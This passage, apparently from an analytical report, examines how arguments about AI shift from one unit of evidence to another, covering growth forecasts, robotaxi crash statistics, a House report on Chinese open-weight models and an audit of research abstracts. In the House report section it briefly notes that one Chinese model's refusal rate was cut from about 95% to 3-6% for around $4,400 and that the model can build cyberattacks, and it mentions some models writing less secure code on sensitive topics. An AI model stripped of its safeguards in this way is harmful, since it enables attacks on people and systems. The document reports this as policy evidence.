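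Two of the four numbers involve a large change of unit. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, such as checking products by camera, but Acemoglu applied it to every kind of AI task. The 27% is the average of two experiments, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%), and he used it for thousands of different tasks. Both bridging assumptions were reasonable guesses in 2024, when there was little other evidence, but AI has changed a great deal since. If 80% of the affected tasks became profitable and the saving were 60%, the same formula would give about 5%.

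In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with other published estimates and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Their range ran from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, so the same method can produce forecasts from negligible to very large, depending on the inputs.

The rule also leaves out some effects, whatever the inputs. It works best for small changes, because large ones alter what people buy and which tasks they do. It covers savings on existing tasks but not new products. It also omits the effect of AI speeding up research, which is what concerns Cotra and Davidson.

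### Slow company figures and fast changes in capability

Evidence on actual workers has so far shown smaller effects than task scores suggest. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and the researchers could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. The study is good evidence that time saved on tasks had little effect on pay by 2024, but the chatbots it covers are far weaker than current systems.

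Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), however, covers a more recent report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. Reduced hiring could leave pay and hours unchanged for people who already have jobs. But the gap is a national total, so it does not show that the companies using AI are the ones that cut hiring. Higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic could also produce a similar gap.

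Company figures can also stay flat while AI improves quickly. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on profit did not change from the previous year, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was climbing from 2.5% towards 41.3%. Companies need time to buy software, retrain staff and change how they work. Also, because the profit question is yes-or-no, the share doesn't rise when the effect grows at companies that already answered yes.

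Bottlenecks add to the delay. In the 100-hour project, if AI goes from ten to a hundred times human speed on its 60% of the work, the overall speed-up rises only from 2.2 to 2.5, which a manager would hardly notice. If AI could then do the other 40% as well, even at only ten times human speed, the speed-up would jump to about 22. A forecaster who had watched only the project's completion times would have had almost no warning. The most useful thing to track in such a project is therefore the work that AI still can't do.

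## Checking a policy claim that goes from an industry to one company

Forecasts about AI usually go from tasks to the whole economy, but policy arguments often go in the other direction, from a claim about an industry or a category of product to a conclusion about one company. Examples are "Robotaxis are safer than human drivers, so this operator's cars are too" and "Chinese AI models are a security risk, so this company's chatbot is one."

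### When the industry's rate fits no company

Suppose 100 operators have 50 serious AI incidents in a year, and 40 of them happen at five operators. The industry average is 0.5 incidents per operator, but those five average 8 and the other 95 average about 0.1. If none of the 95 had more than one incident, 85 operators had none. The industry average is about five times the average for the 95 and one-sixteenth of the average for the five.

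Chance doesn't explain a gap that large. If every operator had a true rate of 0.5 incidents a year and incidents were independent, a given operator would have eight or more incidents in a year about once in 16 million years.

The five operators' size might explain it, though. If they handled 8 million of the industry's 10 million cases, then both groups had five incidents per million cases. A regulator with few inspectors should still start with the five, because most of the harm happens there, but a customer would have no reason to avoid them.

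One operator's own record helps only to a degree. An operator with a clean year is almost certainly unlike the five, since a rate of 8 a year would produce a clean year about once in 3,000 years. But a clean year is 90% likely at a rate of 0.1 and still 37% likely at a rate of 1, so it is weak evidence that the operator is as safe as the other 95. (Insurers handle this with credibility weighting, which combines a company's record with its industry's.)

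### Which industry, or which group?

A company also belongs to many groups, and their incident rates can differ. For example, a hypothetical small insurer might want to know its chance of a serious AI incident next year.

| Group the insurer belongs to | Companies | Had an incident last year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 400 | 2% |
| Companies with fewer than 50 staff | 900 | 6% |
| Customers of the same AI vendor | 200 | 1% |
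| Small insurers that use that vendor | 8 | None |

All four figures are correct. Narrowing the group makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them, so the rate is harder to estimate. The last group is the most similar to the insurer, but its eight clean records are compatible with a rate as high as 31%.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and usually treat it as an objection to defining probability as a frequency. John Venn described it in 1866. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that most other accounts of probability face a version of it. His remedy is to treat probabilities as conditional from the start. "2% given that it is an insurer" and "6% given that it is small" then don't contradict each other, and there is no single true figure for the company. The insurer still has to decide which figure to act on.

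Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem becomes easier when someone has to make many such predictions at once. Using the table, a forecaster who goes by industry and one who goes by size will disagree about every small insurer. With 1,000 small insurers, a year of incidents would show which was closer. Such a comparison is little help in an industry with half a dozen companies, such as robotaxis.

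For a single company, the cause of the incidents is usually the best guide to which group is relevant. If most come from faulty updates by the vendor, the relevant group is the vendor's customers. If most happen because nobody has time to check the AI's work, company size matters more. It also helps to check whether the choice of group affects the decision. An underwriter who refuses cover above a 10% risk would accept the insurer on any of the first three figures and could stop there, but one with a 5% limit needs to find out more about the company.

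### How courts go from general science to one case

Courts face this problem whenever a scientist testifies, because scientists mostly study groups, while a trial is about one person or company. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, separate two kinds of expert evidence. Framework evidence describes a general finding, and diagnostic evidence applies it to the case. A court should admit diagnostic evidence only if the framework is sound, but experts may be unable to apply even a sound framework to a single case.

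For example, psychologists have found that eyewitnesses make more mistakes when the criminal has a weapon or is of another race. Nearly all of these researchers agree that their findings can't show whether a particular witness is mistaken. Many US courts therefore let an expert explain the research and leave the jury to judge the witness. Some courts have excluded the expert instead, and a North Carolina court approved the exclusion of one who had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene. Excluding the expert discards useful information, because jurors who know the general findings are better equipped to judge a particular witness.

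The best-known case about a company is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a lawsuit over discrimination against women. The sociologist William Bielby described research on gender stereotypes at work and then testified that Wal-Mart's own pay and promotion practices left it vulnerable to bias. But he could not say how often stereotypes had affected the company's decisions. In 2011 the Supreme Court called this testimony "worlds away" from proof of a general policy of discrimination. It also quoted criticism of Bielby by Monahan and two other scholars, whose work he had relied on. The ruling shows that research on other employers could not replace evidence about Wal-Mart, but it doesn't show that Wal-Mart treated women fairly.

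In lawsuits over toxic chemicals, courts ask for proof at both levels, which they call general and specific causation. General causation means the chemical can cause the disease at the dose in question. Specific causation means it caused this plaintiff's disease. In 1993, the Supreme Court told judges to check the validity of experts' methods. Faigman and colleagues found 17 federal cases that substantively discussed the distinction between general and specific causation before then, and 512 afterwards. *Differential Etiology*, a law review article, explains that the plaintiff must show that the exposure was more likely than not the cause. Experts usually try to show this by ruling out other possible causes.

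Group figures alone sometimes support that conclusion. Suppose 10 in 10,000 unexposed people get a disease and 25 in 10,000 exposed people do. If the groups are otherwise alike and the chemical only adds cases, 15 of the 25 exposed patients (60%) would not have become ill without it. If we know nothing else about an exposed patient, we can conclude that the chemical probably caused the illness. The share is above half only because exposure more than doubled the rate.

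Suppose that 12 in 1,000 companies using an AI coding tool had a data breach, compared with 10 in 1,000 similar companies without it. The tool would account for about a sixth of the breaches at its users. That might justify warning all of them, but any one user's breach probably had some other cause. A regulator can often act on a finding about the whole group, but someone has to examine a company's logs to hold that company responsible.

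### What crash data show about one robotaxi company

Automated driving has more public incident data than most uses of AI, and people often use this data to rank companies. Lin and colleagues, whose evaluation contract came up earlier, explain why the data rarely supports a ranking.

California's reports of disengagements (when a test car's automated system stops driving) cover each company's own testing, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles does not present them as a comparison between companies. Each company picks its vehicles, routes and test plan, so one that practises difficult turns in heavy traffic will have more disengagements than one that drives around a quiet suburb. The older reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and commercial service had different reporting requirements. California has since broadened its reporting rules, so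 even one company's old and new figures may not be comparable.

Crash counts have a similar problem because they depend on which roads a company drives on, and dividing by miles doesn't correct for that. Here are two invented companies that each drove 10 million miles.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 9 million | 1 million |
| Suburban crashes | 18 (2 per million miles) | 1 (1 per million miles) |
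| City miles | 1 million | 9 million |
| City crashes | 10 (10 per million miles) | 63 (7 per million miles) |
| All crashes per million miles | 2.8 | 6.4 |

Company B's overall rate is more than twice Company A's, although B's rate is lower on both kinds of road. If both companies had driven half their miles in the city, A's rate would have been 6 and B's would have been 4.

But that doesn't prove B is safer either. Ten crashes in a million miles are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 per million miles, which includes B's city rate of 7. Splitting the data by road made the comparison fairer but left fewer crashes in each group, and splitting again by weather or time of day would leave fewer still. Differences in reporting could also shift the result. If Company A learns of only two-thirds of its crashes, its true city rate is 15.

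The most serious crashes are the hardest to compare because they are rare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The Waymo study that Lin and colleagues discuss covered 7.14 million miles, which was far too few, though the company passed that total long ago. Average human drivers would have had about a 92% chance of covering the same distance without a death. The study could compare more common crashes, but its results apply only to similar roads and conditions.

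An industry-wide crash rate would be of little use to a small operator's passengers. Suppose one company drives 95% of all robotaxi miles and has 2 crashes per million miles, while a newcomer drives the other 5% and has 10 per million. The industry's rate is 2.4, which is close to the large company's rate but only about a quarter of the newcomer's. A claim that "robotaxis are safe" may therefore mostly describe one company's cars.

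The reports are still useful for finding problems at a single operator. Several crashes in which one company's cars failed to notice a stopped fire engine would justify an investigation, whatever the rate per mile. A rise in one company's crashes per mile is also worth investigating if its roads and reporting haven't changed. Sometimes one event is enough to justify action, without a crash rate. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It left Waymo's permits in place.

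### The House report on Chinese AI models

In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published a report about a whole category of AI, Chinese "open-weight" models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anyone can download the weights of these models, adapt them and run them on their own servers.

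The chairs compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to trace, because a company can rename a model and build it into another product.

Their main examples are three American companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's origin became public only when an outside developer recognized it. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

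These examples show that large American companies rely on such models, but not how many do, because the committees were looking for users. Their letter to DoorDash cited its founder's post about the company's use of AI, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The chairs describe the three companies as illustrative.

They also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public collection over the previous year, a figure quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The unit is a download. One download could serve all of Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges, while an automated script might download the same model a hundred times without any customer ever using it. So the 41% is a poor estimate of the share of companies, or of AI use, that depends on Chinese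 models.

### Which risks come from the category

Someone deciding whether the report's warnings apply to a particular company needs to know what each risk depends on.

| Risk | What it depends on | How much it varies between Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing puts pressure on the developer | The developer's country | Little |
| New versions cost more or stop coming | Chinese export policy and the developer's licence | Somewhat, since licences differ |
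| Customers' data reaches China | Where the operator runs the model | Depends on the deployment |
| The model writes less secure code on politically sensitive topics | How the developer trained the model | Researchers found this in some models |
| Someone removes the safeguards | Whether the weights are public | Little, and American open-weight models share the risk |
| Replacing the model takes months | How the operator built it into its product | Depends on the deployment |

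The first two risks apply to the whole category. The chairs report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A buyer can't remove these risks by testing a model. They apply mainly to future versions, though, because a company can keep using weights it has already downloaded.

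The risk to user data depends on where the model runs. In April the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) grouped downloadable models with models that customers reach through an API. Queries to an API run from China leave the US. But Airbnb runs its models on servers in the US, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

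Dependence varies even within one company. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The comparison with Huawei fits the embedded model much better than it fits those other uses.

The most alarming figures in the report describe one model, the newest open-weight release from the developer Zhipu. It can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and someone reduced its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is strong evidence of danger from attackers who use Zhipu's model, but almost no evidence that a different model, Qwen, is dangerous when it summarizes support calls at Airbnb. Stopping Airbnb from using Qwen also would not prevent any attacker from using Zhipu's model.

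### The replies

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, wrote that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supported the report and predicted that companies would ignore security to save money.

The main objections came earlier, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator, urged the president in July not to cut off access to Chinese models. According to 观察者网's *白宫被警告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Politico story, the companies argued that a ban would weaken American startups without stopping the models from spreading elsewhere, and asked for targeted safeguards.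 One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would go out of business at once. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times in August called the committees' inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American businesses.

The startups have a financial interest in cheap models. The prediction that hundreds of companies would fail also changes the unit of analysis, from an industry that uses Chinese models to the survival of each company in it. DoorDash's answer suggests that some companies could switch models quickly. But the startups' point about attackers abroad is sound.

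The two sides are also arguing about different measures. The startups object to a general ban, but the chairs want to keep Chinese models out of only federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The startups' objections have much less force against these proposals, which would leave most commercial uses alone. Cursor's customers would have learned about the Moonshot model from such a list, without anyone having to assume that the model was dangerous.

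### The units that rules act on

A lawmaker writing an AI rule has to choose a unit for it. The House proposals use the developer's country, and other rules use different units.

| Unit of the rule | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | EU duties for providers of general-purpose models | The tools, permissions and users that each operator adds |
| Training compute | The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations | A smaller model that learned from a stronger one's answers |
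| System and its use | The EU's high-risk class, which includes software for ranking job applicants | Dangerous uses that aren't on the list, and faults that many systems share |
| Company | A developer's commitment to let in outside auditors | Companies that made no commitment, and what customers do with the product |
| Developer's country | The proposed limits on Chinese models | Differences between models, and risky models from elsewhere |

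A small recruitment firm might rank applicants with a modest open-weight model. If the model is below the EU's compute threshold and the firm has not committed to any audits, only the rule about uses would apply. By contrast, the list of high-risk uses may not cover a very powerful model that its developer uses internally to write code, but a rule about models or an audit of the company could.

Since August 2025, EU rules have required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from such models. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a model's risk also depends on who has access to it and which products include it. An evaluation must account for those conditions to be informative. So even a rule about models requires some evidence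 about deployments, which the provider may not have if other companies run them.

Compute thresholds are useful because a developer can calculate a model's compute before anyone tests the model. But compute is only a rough proxy for ability. US agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers trained models on answers taken from American models, which can give a developer more ability with less computing of its own.

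An audit of a company can find weak procedures that would affect all of its models, but it can't show that each model is safe. The best unit depends on the risk, as in the dispute over whether safety is a property of models. Rules can also overlap, so a model that isn't covered by one is still covered by another.

### When a rule for the whole class is reasonable

A rule can be sensible even if most of the companies it covers would never have caused harm. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same kind of AI and, without a safeguard, 50 of them will each have an incident that costs $10 million. The safeguard costs each company $100,000 and prevents 80% of incidents. Requiring it at all 1,000 companies costs $100 million and prevents 40 incidents, for a net gain of $300 million, although 950 of the companies pay for a safeguard they didn't need.

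The alternative is to test every company first, at $20,000 each, and require the safeguard only for the companies the test flags. Suppose the test also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe companies.

| Policy | Cost | Incidents prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard for everyone | $100 million | 40 | $300 million |
| Test that finds 45 of the 50 | $34 million | 36 | $326 million |
| Test that finds 25 of the 50 | $32 million | 20 | $168 million |

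The test has to identify at least 42 of the 50 risky companies to beat the general rule. The choice therefore depends more on whether anyone can tell the companies apart in advance than on how much they differ.

The House report's case for restricting Chinese models as a category depends on whether testing can reveal a model's faults. The chairs argue that these models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If they are right, a limit on the whole category makes sense where a failure could do great harm, such as in a power grid's control room. If testing can reveal the faults, it would be better to regulate each model individually. For a chatbot that rebooks holidays, the harm may be too small to justify either approach.

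EU law treats this choice as a question of proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure works equally well, and balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. In the example, the better test prevents four fewer incidents than the general rule, so the general rule could still count as necessary. The balancing step is then to compare the $40 million of extra harm the rule prevents with its $66 million of extra cost.

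Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, apply the principle to the evaluations themselves. They suggest starting with a cheap test that gives the model a lot of help, such as pointing it to the faulty lines of code. If the model clearly fails even with that help, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, and the regulator can stop testing. If it passes, a more realistic and expensive test is needed, because success with so much help is only a weak sign of danger. They admit that nobody yet has a good method for weighing a test's information against its burden.

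Waivers can reduce the burden a general rule puts on companies that don't fit the pattern. Under the House proposal, a contractor seeking a waiver should have to show which version of the model it uses, where the model runs, what data the model can access and how quickly the contractor could replace it. Pointing out that most users of Chinese models have had no trouble would not be enough, because that is again a fact about the group.

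## How often arguments change the unit

Striking examples can't show how often arguments change the unit, because people choose examples for their faults. Showing that requires counting how often a claim has a different unit from its evidence. Two other things to count are how often the writer gives no good reason to think the finding carries over and how often the conclusion is false.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 arguments about AI risk. In 60 of them, the claim and the evidence have different units. In 35 of those 60, the writer doesn't support the bridging assumption, and 10 of those 35 conclusions are false. A critic could say that 60%, 35% or 10% of the arguments "get the unit wrong", depending on which group the critic counts. The other 25 conclusions are true even though the bridging assumption was unsupported. Similarly, METR agreed with one of Anthropic's risk ratings despite the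 weak staff survey behind it.

### From the models tested to "AI"

The best figure for the first count comes from *Frontier Lag*. Its two researchers searched OpenAlex, a public index of academic work, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 reported a numerical result from testing at least one named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding. They then used an AI classifier to label each of these papers, from its title and abstract, as drawing a conclusion about the models tested or about AI in general.

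After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, the researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts present findings about particular models as findings about "AI" (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication. If the share were 45% one year, that increase would take it to about 50% the next.

The classifier was about equally accurate on older and newer papers, so a change in its accuracy doesn't explain the rise. In a smaller set that people had also labelled, the share was 42.4% for papers from 2022 to 2024 and 59.9% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

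"AI" can also suggest today's best systems, which few of these papers tested. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading model of the time on an Epoch AI ability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. But most papers don't give a test date, so the researchers usually assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

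### How the researchers corrected the classifier

The classifier flagged only about 42% of abstracts as making general claims. To find out how often it was wrong, the researchers coded a sample of 450 papers without seeing each other's answers. On the 177 papers that both judged relevant, their agreement about whether the abstract made general claims had a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI model, directed by one of the researchers, settled their disagreements, which produced a reference set of 231 papers.

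Compared with that set, the classifier had a sensitivity of about 0.75, meaning it caught three-quarters of the general claims. Its specificity was about 0.95, so it wrongly flagged about one in 20 of the other abstracts. If P is the true share of general claims, the share it flags should be:

Flagged share = P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for P gives:

P = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

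With these figures, P = (0.42 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.37 / 0.70, or about 53%. The researchers used a more elaborate method with the same kind of information and got 52.5%. The estimate is higher than the raw 42% because the classifier missed many more general claims than it falsely identified.

The evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about half", because the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval. Using one coder's labels as the reference gives 50.2%, and using the other's gives 58.6%, which is outside the interval. More than a third of the papers are in a catch-all category outside the five main fields, but the reference set has only two papers from it. Leaving that category uncorrected lowers the estimate to 48.5%. In a trial, two runs of the classifier gave the same abstract the same label only 88.7% of the time, and the interval doesn't account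 for this.

### What the 52.5% leaves out

A general claim can be well supported. *Frontier Lag* puts a paper that tested one weak model in the same category as one that tested a dozen leading models from six companies, although the second has much better grounds for a claim about "LLMs". More than 5,000 of the papers tested several models. If the number of models tested per paper has grown, part of the rise in general claims could reflect better evidence.

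Another of the study's figures comes closer to the second count. Among 8,921 papers in fields where a reader would expect a comparison with people, 790 (8.9%) had three faults at once:

- Their best model was about a generation or more behind the leading one.
- They used basic settings when better ones were available, or didn't report whether the model could reason at length or use tools.
- They made a general claim and had no human comparison.

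The share rises to 36.8% if a general claim or a missing comparison is enough for the third fault, so the share of "unsupported" claims depends heavily on what the analyst requires as support. Readers often can't check whether a claim is supported, because only 21.2% of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on.

The study has no figure for the third count. The researchers didn't repeat any of the tests with a newer model, so they don't know whether any abstract's conclusion is wrong. They also don't know why people write this way. They decided in advance not to name any paper as a bad example. They expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to rely on weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference.

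### Counts of related things

Four other studies offer indirect evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to measure whether AI meets ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) checks how firmly AI leaderboards support claims that one model is better than another. The other two are the review of safety-case research by Lee, Zhu and colleagues and a benchmark audit that Vishwarupe and colleagues published alongside their experiment on scaffolding.

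| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | 791 measures from 257 papers | 57.3% assess a model, 42.6% its outputs and 25.4% how users interact with the outputs |
| Lee, Zhu and colleagues | 112 studies related to safety cases | At most 10% link safety claims to monitoring in use |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | 16 benchmarks, mostly of alignment | None scores whether a model helps users check its answers |
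| Oh | 1,702 pairs of leading models on ten leaderboards | Depending on the leaderboard, the higher-ranked model failed at least one of three tests in 39% to 75% of pairs |

None of these studies counted arguments, so none of the percentages is a rate of unit changes.

Rismani and colleagues' review shows which units researchers have tools to measure. For fairness, 87.5% of measures assess the model or its outputs. (The review's percentages add up to more than 100% because one measure can assess several parts of a system.) A bank that wants to know whether its whole lending process is fair, including the staff who can overrule the software, will therefore find few measures designed for that. But the review doesn't show how often people use measures of a model to support claims about something larger, because it didn't record their claims. Measuring the model is appropriate when the claim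 is about the model. The review also counts all measures equally, whether one paper or thousands of companies use them.

The 10% in the safety-case review describes research papers, not safety cases that companies have written. Many of the 112 studies propose methods or templates, and several don't concern AI at all. A company could follow a template that never mentions monitoring and still monitor its product closely. The review also gives no exact count for the 10%. It classifies 17 studies (15%) as explicitly using evidence from real operation, so the 10% presumably refers to something narrower, such as monitoring that triggers a decision when a safety claim stops being true.

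For the benchmark audit, two trained coders from outside the research team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features, with a high overall kappa of 0.87. When in doubt, they chose the lower score. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this conservative, but it makes their main finding, that benchmarks leave things out, more likely. Vishwarupe and colleagues also chose influential benchmarks instead of a random sample. Even in a random sample, finding a feature in none of 16 benchmarks would be compatible with up to 17% of all benchmarks having it. The audit covers what benchmarks score, not how often people use those scores to make claims about deployed products.

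Oh's study is the most relevant to changes of unit because it tests the inference from an average to the individual tasks behind it. Oh took up to 20 top models from each leaderboard and compared every pair. To pass, the model with the better average had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, lead by more than a small fraction of the variation between tasks, and stay ahead no matter which tasks were removed, up to a fifth of them. It failed at least one of these tests in slightly over half of all pairs.

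At many major AI conferences, more than 30% of abstracts claim "state-of-the-art" results. We can't multiply 30% by a half and conclude that 15% of papers make an unsupported claim to be the best, because the half is a share of model pairs, not of papers. It includes pairs such as the 14th and 15th models on a leaderboard, which nobody calls state of the art. Many of the papers also don't use these leaderboards.

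A limited search found no direct count of unit changes in safety cases. There may be counts for forecasts or policy documents, but none of the studies above covers them. Applying the 52.5% figure to any of these would mean assuming that their writers choose words as academics do in abstracts, and there is no evidence for that. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a review of how AI products can fail in use, is a good model of restraint because it warns that it is not a study of prevalence and that results from simulations and deliberate attacks are not direct estimates of how often failures occur in deployment.

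### How readers take claims about groups

Research in psychology suggests that many readers take a claim like "AI fails at diagnosis" to mean more than that the tested models failed. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) surveyed psychology researchers and members of the public about claims such as "Participants judged X as morally worse than Y", which are usually based on group averages. Most people in both groups thought such a claim was meant to describe most of the participants.

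It often doesn't. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, the paper that reports the survey, the researchers found published claims that described only a minority of participants, and sometimes a tiny one. They also used simulations to show that a pattern can appear in the averages when no participant shows it. Suppose two people rate three chatbots:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
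|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Second person | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The chatbots rank A, B, C by their averages. The first person ranks them A, C, B, and the second ranks them B, A, C. So "users prefer A to B and B to C" matches the averages, but neither user holds both preferences.

The survey was about psychology claims concerning groups of people. It doesn't show that a doctor who reads "LLMs fail at diagnosis" would take it to mean most language models, although that seems likely.

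Editors sometimes advise researchers to report results in the past tense, as in "the models failed", so that they sound like a description of one study. This may not work well. *Generics in science communication* reports that members of the public judged past-tense conclusions to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A writer who wants to limit a claim to two models would do better to name them, though the study's result on tense doesn't show how much that would help.

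### How to make a direct count

An audit of safety cases, forecasts or policy documents could use much of the same method as *Frontier Lag*. The auditor would first choose a sampling frame, the full list of documents that the result will describe. For policy, this might be every report on AI that a country's legislative committees published in 2026, from which the auditor would pick 200 at random. Safety cases and forecasts would each need a separate list and a separate rate. There may be few enough published safety cases to audit them all, but the result would still leave out those that companies keep private.

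The auditor also has to choose what to count. If one report contains 40 arguments and another contains two, counting arguments lets the first report dominate. Coding only the main argument in each report avoids that, and the result is the share of reports whose main argument changes the unit.

Next, the auditor writes the coding rules. A coder might fill in this record for the bank's customer-service assistant from the discussion of safety cases:

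| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant won't reveal one customer's data to another |
| Unit of the claim | A deployment |
| Unit of the evidence | A response to a test prompt |
| Are the units the same? | No |
| Support for the bridging assumption | None given |
| Is the claim reassuring or alarming? | Reassuring |
| Was the conclusion true? | Not yet known |

The fourth and fifth fields provide the first two counts, and the last provides the third. Recording whether each claim is reassuring or alarming would show whether writers change the unit more often in one direction. The rules also need an "unclear" option, because even expert reviewers cannot always identify the unit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows this for the term "AI model".

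Two coders should then try the rules on a few documents and rewrite any that they interpret differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues found two ambiguous definitions this way before their main coding began. The auditor should also decide beforehand how much agreement is enough and what to do if the coders fall short. The *Frontier Lag* researchers had planned to stop and revise their method if kappa fell below 0.80 on which model was a paper's main one. It was 0.68, but the check they ran measured something easier and gave 0.90, so they carried on. (Agreement on general claims, which matters more for the 52.5%, did meet its lower target of 0.75.)

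Two coders can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that their labels are right. Someone who knows the subject should help settle the disagreements and also check some of the labels on which the coders agreed.

Suppose one trained coder reads all 200 reports and flags 120 of them (60%) for a change of unit. Two experts independently code a random 100 of the same reports and agree on final labels. Measured against those labels, the first coder has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The earlier formula then gives:

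P = (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%

That is about 114 of the 200 reports. The coder would correctly flag about 103 of those and mistakenly flag about 17 of the other 86, which gives the 120 flagged reports.

The correction is small here because the coder's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It matters much more when changes of unit are rare. If the same coder flagged 25% of reports, most of the flags would be mistakes, and the corrected share would be only about 7%, less than a third of the uncorrected figure.

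The 57% should also be reported with a range. With 200 reports, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 10 points either way. The coder's error rates are also estimates, and if the true specificity were 0.7, the corrected share would be 50%. Coding more reports would reduce the sampling error, but reducing the uncertainty in the error rates requires more expert labels.

The third count would take the longest. Coders can check a forecast that AI will cut a company's staff by 20% in two years once that time has passed. A claim that a model won't cause severe harm is harder to check, because a year would usually pass without a known disaster whether the claim was true or the company was lucky. Coders would have to mark many of those claims "not yet known".

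## How much to discount a claim when the unit changes

Suppose a hospital has no evidence about an AI tool's error rate on its own cases, but reads that the tool makes errors in 2% of cases at other hospitals. That figure is still informative, but the hospital should discount it because hospitals differ. Discounting mainly means being less certain. The hospital's best guess might stay at 2% while the range around it widens to, say, 0.4% to 4.8%. Discounting can also move the best guess up or down.

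There are five ways to discount a claim. The first four are ordered from least to most new data needed. The fifth, judgment, comes last because its results are the hardest to check.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim at the unit measured | It needs no new data or assumptions | The decision may need the wider claim |
| Bound it | The limits hold whether or not the bridging assumption is true | The range is often wide |
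| Mix group and local data | It makes good use of a small local sample | It needs results from comparable sites |
| Measure locally | The evidence is about the right site | It takes time, and may be impossible before launch |
| Weigh the bridging assumption by judgment | It is always available | Nobody may ever learn whether the inputs were right |

### Restating the claim

A writer can narrow "the tool is wrong in 2% of cases" to "the tool was wrong in 2% of cases at the 20 hospitals in the study". The unit then stays the same, so the claim needs no bridging assumption.

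Palia and colleagues suggest choosing the wording of each claim by classifying whether the evidence supports it, partly supports it, doesn't support it, contradicts it or is indeterminate. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable result, so that reviewers don't have to record a weak test as a pass or a fail.

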